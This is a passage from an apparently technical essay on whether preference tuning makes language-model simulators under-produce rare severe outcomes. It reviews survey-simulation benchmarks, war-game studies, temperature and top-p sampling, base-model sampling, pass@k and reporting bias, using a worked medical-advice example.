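A poor score can reflect either too little variety or the wrong preference. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A 95% is too narrow, and one that gives A 30% has the preference backwards, yet their average losses are nearly the same (0.93 and 0.95, where the best possible is 0.61). The narrow model is more accurate, because its favourite is still the most common choice. Binz and colleagues therefore used accuracy to test whether tuning had only made models more deterministic. If it had, accuracy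 should have stayed the same or improved. Instead it fell, which showed that tuning had also changed which answers the models favoured.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scores how well models predict the distribution of a group's answers, and its results are more mixed. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. Large tuned models usually beat their base models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. Tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them where opinion is divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, better instruction following and lower entropy. They read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the comparison also mixes two methods.

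The medical example resembles a question where most people agree, but a simulator can do well on such questions without ever predicting the rare answers. SimBench scores a simulator by comparing its error with that of a uniform guess, where error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true distributions. If the true chances are 90%, 9% and 1%, a simulator that always predicts no harm has an error of 0.10, and a uniform guess has an error of 0.57. That simulator would score about 82 out of 100. The best average score of any model on SimBench was 40.8.

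The most direct test of whether preferences cause the narrowing comes from Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* They trained copies of the same model on the same human-written forum answers and varied only how much each answer counted. The weight of answer i was proportional to exp(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is its score in readers' votes, standardised within each question. All answers count equally at λ = 0, and at λ = 1 an answer one standard deviation above average counts about 7.4 times as much as one the same distance below.

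Stronger weighting made the models give less probability to human answers left out of training. This happened whether the weights favoured popular or unpopular answers, and randomly shuffled weights lowered the probability at least as much. The drop therefore came from weighting the answers unevenly, and the votes only determined which answers lost probability. DPO had a similar effect when Yuan and colleagues applied it to a model they had already fitted to the human answers.

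In their theory, λ equals 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. The experiment used values of λ no higher than 1. The β values that Slocum and colleagues report would correspond to λ values of 10 to 100 if the rewards are on a comparable scale, so ordinary preference tuning could have a larger effect. However, the experiment concerns answers that people wrote, not events that happened to them, and a typical human answer can become less likely for reasons other than the loss of rare answers.

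Training on human answers can restore variety, but it may introduce other errors. Yuan and colleagues found that fitting a model directly to human answers brought both the average style and the variation between people closer to human levels, and worked better than persona prompts. In the Megastudy, Ahn and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on people's survey answers had a median spread ratio of 0.93, up from 0.63. But the typical gap between the simulated and human averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on the 100-point scale.

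### Simulations that vary too much

Some simulations exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four Claude and Llama models the demographic details of people who had answered two large surveys. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. In the survey of values across countries, the simulated groups differed where the real groups did not in up to 41% of the cases tested.

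The same simulation can vary too much between groups and too little within them. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested three models on US surveys of political opinion. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, while the standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times that of real respondents. These two errors can partly cancel, so a realistic overall spread doesn't guarantee realistic variation within a group.

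In the medical example, suppose the severe-harm rate is 0.5% for younger patients and 1.5% for older ones, with equal numbers of each. A simulator that doubled the gap around the same average would give 0% and 2%. The overall rate would still be correct at 1%, but the advice would appear to cause no severe harm in younger patients.

Bang and colleagues also found that common ways of adding variety, such as a higher temperature or an instruction to avoid stereotypes, made each simulated person less consistent. With the Qwen model, agreement between two rounds of answers fell to 33–59% of the human level. Their alternative gives each simulated person stable traits, such as an interest in politics and views that depart from the party line on some issues. Inconsistency is a fault when simulating opinions, but not necessarily when simulating consequences. Two real patients with the same description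 can have different outcomes, so rollouts should differ by chance, with each outcome appearing at the right rate.

### Simulated crises

War games involve outcomes closer to the severe harms that rollouts are meant to find. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight fictional nations interact over 14 turns, with the same language model controlling all of them. On each turn, a nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The study included GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without instruction or safety tuning. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points. In the neutral one, without an initial conflict, the shares of violent and nuclear actions were:

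| Model | Violent, not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The difference between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 is what one would expect if tuning removes severe outcomes. The GPT-4 games could still vary a good deal without including any violence. In some, the overall escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn.

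But the base model's rate is a poor estimate of the real risk. GPT-4-Base ordered nuclear strikes about a third as often as it sent messages, and it once justified an attack mainly by saying that its nation had the weapons. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models were. Tuning may therefore have corrected a large overestimate of the risk, but we can't tell from the results whether it also removed the small, real possibility of a nuclear strike.

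The comparison is also an imperfect test of tuning. To fit GPT-4-Base's shorter context window, the researchers left the history of past actions out of its prompt. They used a top-p of 0.9 for every model, which can exclude unlikely actions. A separate model, GPT-3.5 at temperature zero, described the consequences of every turn, so the simulated world added little variety. With only ten games per starting point, the absence of nuclear strikes is compatible with a true strike rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

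More recent war games suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that four models started wars at very different rates under the same baseline conditions. Changing the game to a world with several major powers raised the rate of war by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 30 for Anthropic's Sonnet.

Tuned models can also be too aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which language models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Many games have no such comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), for example, simulates a dispute over Greenland but has no results from human players, and it recommends that policy students or experts play the same game.

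### Testing for missing severe outcomes

None of these studies directly tests whether tuning makes a model leave out unlikely severe events. The noodle experiment has an uncommon outcome with a known frequency, but that outcome, declining to buy noodles, is harmless, and the experiment included no base model. The war games by Rivera and colleagues include a severe outcome and a base model, but nobody knows how often such a crisis would really lead to a nuclear strike. Even a comparison with human players would show only how people act in a game.

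Someone who has real results for similar situations can at least check their own simulator against them. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) propose such a check for surveys in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They simulate answers to questions with known human results, then find how many simulated answers they can use before the confidence intervals miss the human results too often. In their example, the true share is 40%, the simulated share is 60%, and the interval misses the true share from about 18 answers onwards. For the medical simulator, even 1,000 records of patients who received similar advice would contain only about ten severe cases.

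## Whether a higher temperature brings rare outcomes back

If a check against real records shows that a simulator writes too few severe cases, the easiest thing to change is the temperature. Sampling at temperature T replaces each next-token probability pᵢ with:

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so odds of 100 to 1 between two tokens shrink to 10 to 1. The tokens' ranking by probability stays the same at every temperature.

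### When temperature is the right correction

Suppose tuning raised the probability of every outcome to the power γ, and suppose temperature acted directly on outcomes. Setting T = γ would then undo the damage exactly, since (p^γ)^(1/γ) = p. In the medical example, sharpening with γ = 2 left severe harm at 0.012%, and a temperature of 2 brings back the original chances:

| Temperature, after sharpening with γ = 2 | No harm | Minor harm | Severe harm |
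|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.012% |
| 1.5 | 95.3% | 4.4% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 17.0% | 3.9% |

The user has to know γ to choose the right temperature, though. At T = 1.5 severe harm still appears at a quarter of its true rate, and at T = 3 it appears at four times its true rate. Someone with enough patient records to choose the right temperature could get the rate of severe harm directly from those records, without the simulation. The method is more useful if they choose T using well-documented kinds of advice and then apply it to new kinds, but that works only if tuning sharpened the model's outputs by the same amount for both.

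Raising the temperature works less well when tuning has penalised one particular outcome. In the other worked example, the severe story had a reward 1 lower than the rest, with β = 0.5, and its probability fell to 0.14%. A temperature of about 1.5 restores severe harm to 1%, but it also raises minor harm to about 17%, when the true figure is 9%. This happens because a higher temperature flattens every ratio, including the ratio of minor harm to no harm, which tuning had left correct. With the made-up harm values used before, the expected harm would be about 1.17, close to the true 1.09, so a user who looked only at the average would miss the error. At β = 0.1, restoring severe harm to 1% with the same reward gap takes a temperature of about 3.5, which raises minor harm to 34%.

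### Tokens and whole stories

These calculations apply temperature to outcomes, but sampling software applies it to tokens. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick random numbers, Ansari (2026) points out that finding an answer's probability at a new temperature requires recomputing the probabilities at every token, not just raising the answer's old probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Slocum and colleagues contrast this with a temperature on whole responses, which raises the probability of each finished text to the power 1/T and rescales once over all texts. Only the whole-response version always preserves the order of texts from most to least likely.

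The difference matters because sharpening acts on whole texts. Suppose the first token of a story settles its outcome, and that recovery and minor harm can each be written in one way, but severe harm in ten equally likely ways. Sharpening the texts with γ = 2 then cuts the probability of severe harm to about 0.0012%. A temperature of 2 on whole texts would bring it back to 1%, but the same temperature on tokens would bring it back to only 0.32%. Applying the temperature to tokens flattens the choice of outcome correctly, but flattening the choice among the ten wordings has no effect because they are already equally likely.

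A user can't simply turn up whole-response temperature. The training method by Slocum and colleagues, which splits the KL penalty into two parts, in effect builds this temperature into the model. They compared it with ordinary temperature on a DPO model asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At T = 1.4, the DPO model's stories contained many strings that are not words, and one turned into fragments of computer code.

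### What top-p does to a 1% outcome

Many users keep a top-p filter on to remove such nonsense. In the original medical example, if one token decides the outcome, a filter set at 0.95 drops severe harm and leaves 90.9% no harm and 9.1% minor harm. Even a million rollouts will then contain no severe cases.

Raising the temperature before filtering doesn't bring back the right rate either. The filter keeps the least likely option only if the others add up to less than 95%, so severe harm needs a probability above 5% to be kept. In this example, its probability passes 5% at a temperature of about 1.65. Below that temperature the simulator produces no severe cases, and above it more than 5% of rollouts are severe, so no temperature gives a rate of 1%.

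The result changes if the story reaches the outcome in steps. If the pain gets worse in 10% of stories and the appendix bursts in 10% of those, severe harm still has a probability of 1%. But each step is now a choice between a 90% option and a 10% option, and top-p of 0.95 keeps both. Whether the filter deletes a rare outcome therefore depends on how the story reaches it, which the user can't easily see.

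Ansari's measurements show that a filter's average effect can be small but still large enough to matter for rare outcomes. He computed the exact probability that models give each number when asked for a random integer from 1 to 30. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 typically moved the distribution only 3.5 percentage points further from even, much less than tuning did. But 3.5 points is more than three times the whole probability of severe harm in the medical example. In the most extreme case, a small Qwen model at temperature 0.7, the filter cut the available numbers from 30 to 5 on one computer and to 11 on another. The results differed because tiny rounding differences determined which numbers the filter kept.

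### Good and bad tokens in the same tail

Without a filter, a higher temperature also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examine how much validity is lost as diversity increases. They call a text valid if it is an acceptable answer to the prompt. Validity is the total probability of valid texts. Diversity is the effective number of valid texts the model produces, divided by the number that exist, so it equals 1 when every valid text is equally likely.

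They first had a Qwen model write a story beginning with "In", tried candidates for the next token far down the ranked list, completed each story, and had a language model judge the results. The token ranked 507th led to a good story about an inebriated streetlamp, but the 508th was a Chinese word that spoiled the sentence. The token ranked 35,007th was "Darth", which led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle. A filter that admits "Darth" also admits thousands of tokens that ruin the text. The judge agreed with human labels about 81% of the time, so the boundary between good and bad tokens is approximate, but the two are clearly mixed together in the ranking.

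The long tail of the distribution adds to the difficulty. Banayeeanzade and colleagues find that a few top tokens usually have most of the probability, followed by a very long tail. Each bad token in the tail is extremely unlikely, but there are so many that a higher temperature can make their combined probability large. Suppose one sensible token has 99% of the probability and 80,000 senseless ones share the last 1% evenly. At a temperature of 1.2 the senseless tokens together get about 12%, and at 1.5 they get two thirds. An even tail is the worst case, and the combined probability of a real tail grows more slowly with temperature, but even a small risk per token adds up over the hundreds of tokens in a rollout. With a 1% risk of nonsense at each token, only about 13% of 200-token rollouts would contain none, and with a 2% risk, fewer than 2% would.

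They prove two theorems about how these losses accumulate. One covers any rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens and drops the rest, even if the cutoff changes from token to token. It treats the kept tokens as equally likely and assumes that the text has a number of hard positions, where excluding every bad token also excludes some fixed share of the valid continuations. If a rule produces mostly valid texts, the share of all valid texts it can reach shrinks exponentially with the number of hard positions. For example, suppose a rule loses at least 10% of the valid continuations at each hard position unless it accepts about a 5% risk of a bad token there. With 50 such positions, a rule whose texts are valid 80% of the time can reach less than 1% of all valid texts.

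The theorem about temperature assumes a more favorable ranking, in which every valid token ranks above every invalid one. It also assumes that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next, that all valid texts have the same length, and that the number of valid choices depends only on the position in the text. Even under these assumptions, a temperature low enough to keep texts valid makes the choice among valid tokens uneven, and the loss of diversity multiplies at every position with more than one valid choice. As the required validity approaches 100%, each such position at least halves the upper limit on diversity. If 95% of texts must be valid, ten such positions limit diversity to about 11%, and twenty to about 1.3%.

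A simulator shouldn't aim for a diversity of 1, though, because a perfectly accurate one would score only 0.48 if each medical outcome were a single text. The argument does apply to rollouts in one respect, since raising the temperature may spoil the text before sampling reaches unlikely tokens.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the theory on tasks with a known list of valid answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct generated strings of two, three or four random digits, the trade-off between validity and diversity was worse for longer strings, and worse still when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum. When they asked for a random US state, a higher temperature evened out the probabilities of the states, but a lot of probability went to invalid answers before the states were close to equally likely.

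Giving the sampler the number of valid tokens at each step was enough for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce all the states equally often, with no invalid answers. The model had already ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the usual filters had failed only because they cut the list in the wrong place. The same information was not enough when the task was to generate digits with a condition on their sum, because valid and invalid tokens were mixed in the ranking. A simulated illness is probably more like the digits task, since whether a token makes sense depends on everything earlier in the story.

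### Help at one token, harm at the next

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) explains the same trade-off with a simple model that differs from the true distribution at only two tokens. A higher temperature helps at one, where the model gives too little probability to some sensible options, and hurts at the other, where the model already gives a little probability to nonsense. In a story about a stomach ache, a higher temperature may help at the token that decides whether the fever breaks, but it can only do damage halfway through the word "appendicitis", and an ordinary temperature setting applies to both.

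They measure precision, the share of the model's outputs that are plausible, and recall, the share of the true distribution that the model covers. Recall is close to what a search for rare outcomes needs. They prove that as the temperature rises, the upper limit on both falls towards the share of all possible token sequences that make sense, which is tiny for natural language. In their simple model, recall typically rises at first, peaks, and then falls below where it started.

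In an experiment with known probabilities, researchers trained models to write multiplication problems but deliberately under-represented some digits in the training data. Raising the temperature brought those digits back at first, but raising it further reduced recall to zero. On two harder tasks, competitive programming and story writing, recall rose little or not at all before it fell.

Verine and colleagues conclude that developers should train models for coverage, then lower the temperature if the outputs are too erratic. One of their training methods raised a small model's recall on stories from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no loss of precision. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw numbers from mathematical distributions whose names and parameters were given in the prompt. The typical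 error on distributions the models had not trained on fell by a factor of two to four. But someone asking about a stomach ache can't supply a distribution and its parameters.

### The right amount of variety in the wrong places

A user might try raising the temperature until the measured variety of the simulator's outputs matches that of reality. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tried this with OLMo. They gave the model the openings of passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the real ones. At ordinary settings, the model's continuations had lower entropy, given the opening, than the real ones. The entropies matched at a temperature of about 1.9.

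The continuations themselves still didn't match the real ones, and part of their extra variety came from text that people wouldn't write. About 7% of their probability fell outside the range of the real continuations. They were also less predictable to a separate language model, with an average loss of 4.94 compared with 4.68 for the real text.

Wu and Farnia's alternative draws several continuations and reweights them to increase entropy while staying close to the original samples. Only about 2% of its probability fell outside the real range, but it didn't reproduce the data either. Its loss was 3.71, well below that of the real text, so its continuations were too predictable.

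This experiment uses OLMo as a base model, so it doesn't test whether temperature can undo preference tuning. But it does show a more general problem, which is that one measure of variety can't determine a whole distribution. In the reward-gap example, a user who raised T until severe harm reached 1% would similarly get the rate of minor harm wrong.

### Do tuned models ignore temperature?

*The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a 2026 study of simulated survey answers, found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did not restore the spread that DPO had removed. In the most collapsed model, answers varied about half as much as real people's answers, and that ratio changed by no more than 0.03 across the temperatures tested. But sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and the study tested no higher temperature, which would have flattened it. The study is good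 evidence that the distribution itself is narrow, but it doesn't show whether flattening it would restore the spread.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) used higher temperatures, 1.5 and in some cases 2. The extra randomness mostly changed the format and length of the answers and hardly affected the ratings. One model became so wordy that it stopped giving ratings.

A model's answers can seem unaffected by temperature even when their probabilities change exactly as the formula predicts. Ansari found that one tuned Gemma model gave the number 17 a probability of 99.96% when asked for a random integer from 1 to 30. If a single token decided the answer and the other 29 numbers shared the rest evenly, 17 would still have a probability of about 90% at a temperature of 2. The other numbers would each be about 240 times more likely than before, but someone who drew only ten answers would probably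 see 17 about nine times and conclude that the temperature had no effect.

Other studies find clear gains. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which also simulated surveys, low temperatures made the simulated respondents all give the same answer to several questions. Higher temperatures substantially reduced this problem but produced more invalid responses, so the study used 0.9 as a compromise. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that raising the temperature added variety beyond the gain from having a model think in languages other than English. Mixing languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as English alone at 2.

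The best evidence for temperature comes from tasks where one success among many attempts is enough. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) tested a tuned Qwen model on a set of programming problems. At a temperature of 0.8, the model solved 85.1% of them at least once in 100 attempts. The best of the 12 temperatures tested, 2.6, raised this to 91.0%, but performance dropped steeply near 3. The team's standard settings include top-p of 0.95, which would help explain how the model still wrote working code at 2.6 if they also used it in this test.

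Fithian and colleagues compared this with a model trained on its own deliberately varied solutions, which solved 96.0%. They also scored how much the structure of the working programs differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.072 at the ordinary temperature, 0.175 at a temperature of 2.6, and 0.264 for the retrained model. They conclude that temperature recovers some coverage but not structural variety. Their figures support a milder conclusion, since a temperature of 2.6 closed about 54% of the gap to the retrained model on both measures, although no temperature matched the retrained model's structural variety.

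Slocum and colleagues found that raising the temperature gave a similar partial gain on hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each. Their method beat the ordinary DPO model by 10% and the DPO model with a raised temperature by 4%, so temperature alone produced more than half of the improvement. On easy and medium problems the ordinary temperature worked best, and 1.2 was too high in nearly all their tests. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports that a single temperature, chosen to suit the number of attempts, usually does almost as well as the best mixture of several.

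So tuned models do respond to temperature, and raising it can help a search. But these successes come from mathematics and programming, where a checker can easily discard every bad attempt. A garbled rollout is harder to discard automatically, and a plausible but impossible one is harder still.

### The chat template

The format of the prompt may partly explain why a tuned model's outputs stay narrow at higher temperatures. Chat software wraps each message in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared this template with the bare instruction on five tuned models and nine tasks in *The Price of Format*. The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short everyday stories, the average embedding distance was 0.38 with the bare instruction and 0.19 with the template.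 In another test, they asked for a random news item 1,024 times. Nearly all the stories were about science with the template, while the bare instruction also produced sport, health and politics.

Raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but much less with the template. The template also lowered the entropy of the next token early in the answer, which suggests that the first few tokens set the answer's direction. If the patient recovers in the first sentence of a medical rollout, sampling the later tokens at a higher temperature will mostly change how the recovery is described.

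Dropping the template is easy to try on a model whose raw input the user controls, but it can make the model less capable. In a smaller Llama model that Yun and colleagues trained themselves, the share of checkable instructions it followed fell from 31% to 16% without the template, and its score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%. A simulator that follows fewer instructions may also ignore the patient's age or the advice it is meant to test.

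### What a search gains from a higher temperature

Whether a higher temperature is worth the extra nonsense depends on what the user wants from the rollouts. In the reward-gap example, a 95% chance of seeing a severe case takes about 2,200 rollouts at a temperature of 1. At about 1.5, the rate of severe harm returns to 1%, so 299 rollouts are enough if all of them are readable. If only 30% are readable, it takes about 1,000, still less than half the original number. Raising the temperature reduces the number of rollouts needed as long as more than about 14% of them are readable. This assumes that severe stories are no more likely to be garbled than others, and that someone can tell which stories are garbled. Combining a higher temperature with prompting methods such as verbalized sampling may widen the range of outcomes further.

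Counting the severe cases at that temperature would not give a trustworthy rate, because the count depends on the T the user chose. With access to token probabilities, the user could correct for this by importance sampling. But even a perfect correction would give only the tuned model's own rate of severe harm, which is 0.14%, when the true rate is 1%.

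## Whether sampling from the base model brings rare outcomes back

A user who can run the base model can sample from the distribution as it was before tuning, without guessing how far to raise the temperature. If severe harm occurs in the base model's rollouts at the true rate of 1%, a search needs far fewer rollouts than with the sharpened simulator. This works only if the base model's outputs are more varied than the tuned model's, and if that variation resembles what happens to patients.

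### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One is Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three are from the Tülu 3 project, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. Measured by χ², a standard statistic, the tuned models' answers were about ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The SFT version was the least uneven of the four tuned models.

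The base model also answered 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin, so tuning may have exaggerated a bias the model had already learned from human text. The 70-billion-parameter base model spread its answers less evenly than the 8-billion one, so a more capable base model isn't necessarily a better source of random draws.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, three of the four large tuned models came closer to an even spread than the large base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Only about 0.15% of random sequences of ten such numbers have no repeats, yet having no repeats was the most common result for every tuned model. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as random sequences do.

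West and Potts also tested the models in two games that punish predictability. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat its likeliest choice. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the model's likeliest hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
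|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, but its play was still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, it typically gave its most likely move a probability of about 0.5, compared with the ideal of one third.

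West and Potts raised the temperature of the small tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the numbers these models generated were still less evenly distributed. They suggest that much of the added probability went to invalid answers.

These are good tests of predictability, but in all of them the ideal is to give every option an equal chance, and none of the options is rare. A simulator that leaned towards making outcomes equally likely would do well at hide-and-seek but would write severe harms far too often.

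### Many attempts at one problem

Mathematics and programming offer a closer comparison, because some problems are so hard for a model that a correct solution is a rare outcome. Researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula gives the chance of seeing at least one severe case in k rollouts, with p as the probability of a severe case in a single rollout.

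Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to about 30%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has about a 10% chance of solving the second.

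Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. Training increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

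Two of their other tests relate to remedies discussed earlier. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still did better. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left single-attempt success about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, so the penalty did not protect coverage in this case.

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, and base models may guess more. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar standard on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, using another language model to judge the reasoning. On two years of AIME, a difficult mathematics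 competition, the base model's advantage disappeared, and the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. On Minerva, training brought no improvement even by this standard. The two checks are hard to reconcile completely because one covers few problems and the other relies on a fallible judge.

Work from 2026 shows that the result depends on the training and the task:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose its likeliest token, and that it got right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts.
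- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) added guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of the model's ability, and the trained models beat their base models even at 256 attempts.
- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and the resulting model solved three AIME problems that neither the base model nor an ordinarily trained version solved.
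- *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts. The trained models were well ahead up to 64 attempts, and the gap narrowed towards 256.
- Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models that search for information in steps. With 64 attempts, training raised the number of questions solved from 77 to 81 out of 100. The model gained five questions and lost one, a split that chance could easily produce, and its starting point was already a tuned model.

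Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to SFT. They trained a small model from scratch and found that applying reinforcement learning directly to it improved results with both one attempt and 32. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning still improved results with one attempt but worsened them with 32. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where models trained without SFT kept most of their variety. But Yue and colleagues also skipped SFT in their mathematics tests, and their base models still overtook the trained ones given enough attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the base model to overtake.

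The same experiment gives some direct evidence that varied examples help. Training on about 23 solutions per problem instead of one made SFT better than reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts.

### What a checker adds

All these studies check outputs against an answer key or program tests, so one success among hundreds of failures is easy to find. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that a base model's advantage depends on having many attempts and a perfect verifier. Rollouts have no such verifier, so severe cases that could not really happen would inflate a count, much as a classifier's false alarms do.

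Guessing is also much easier when there are few possible answers. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes another method of training models to reason, leaves multiple-choice questions out of its pass@k tests for this reason. The medical example has only three outcomes, so if a simulator ignored the advice and picked one at random, a third of its rollouts would end in severe harm, and a set of ten would almost always include at least one that did.

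The ideal probability also differs between math problems and simulations. Any increase in p is an improvement on a math problem, because the ideal is to solve it every time, but a simulator that should write severe harm 1% of the time is wrong at both 0.01% and 30%. Pass@k can't detect that 30% is too high. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes, at very large k it measures only the share of problems with a nonzero chance of success. Pass@k is therefore useful for finding one severe case, but not for estimating its probability.

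### How often things happen and how often people write about them

There is some evidence that base models get probabilities right on questions with known answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. On questions where 70% of a calibrated model's samples agree, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated by this measure, but instruction-tuned models were not.

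Their explanation starts from the pretraining objective. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by giving less probability to the answers it rated most likely. Pretraining should remove such errors if the model can estimate how likely each answer is before generating any text.

That condition may fail for rollouts. The base models were no longer reliably calibrated when they reasoned at length before answering, and a rollout also produces a long text before it reaches its outcome. The test also checks calibration only on the most common answer. In the medical example, a simulator that wrote no harm 90% of the time and minor harm 10% of the time would be calibrated on its top answer but would never produce a severe case.

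People don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen, a mismatch researchers call reporting bias. Even a base model that matched its training text exactly would therefore not match how often events happen in the world. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in which news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers leave out what readers take for granted and discuss unusual events at length. As a result, text overrepresents unlikely events relative to likely ones.

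Stomach aches probably follow this pattern, since few people write about one that went away. Suppose people write about 1% of the cases with no harm, 5% of those with minor harm and half of those with severe harm. These reporting rates are invented, like the true chances:

| Outcome | True chance | Share that people write about | Share of the resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 90% | 1% | 49% |
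| Minor harm | 9% | 5% | 24% |
| Severe harm | 1% | 50% | 27% |

A base model that learned this text perfectly would write severe harm 27 times too often. Sharpening would then bring the simulator closer to the true rate, and with γ = 2, severe harm would fall from 27% to about 20%. The untuned GPT-4 that ordered so many nuclear strikes in the war games may have had a similar fault, since fiction and history describe more wars than quiet years.

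Here too, reweighting would help only someone who already knew how often each outcome happens.

Reporting bias can also hide an outcome. If a painkiller taken for the stomach ache damages the liver months later, and neither the patient nor the doctor connects the two, no text will describe the damage as a result of the advice. Sampling more rollouts from the base model is unlikely to reveal that outcome.

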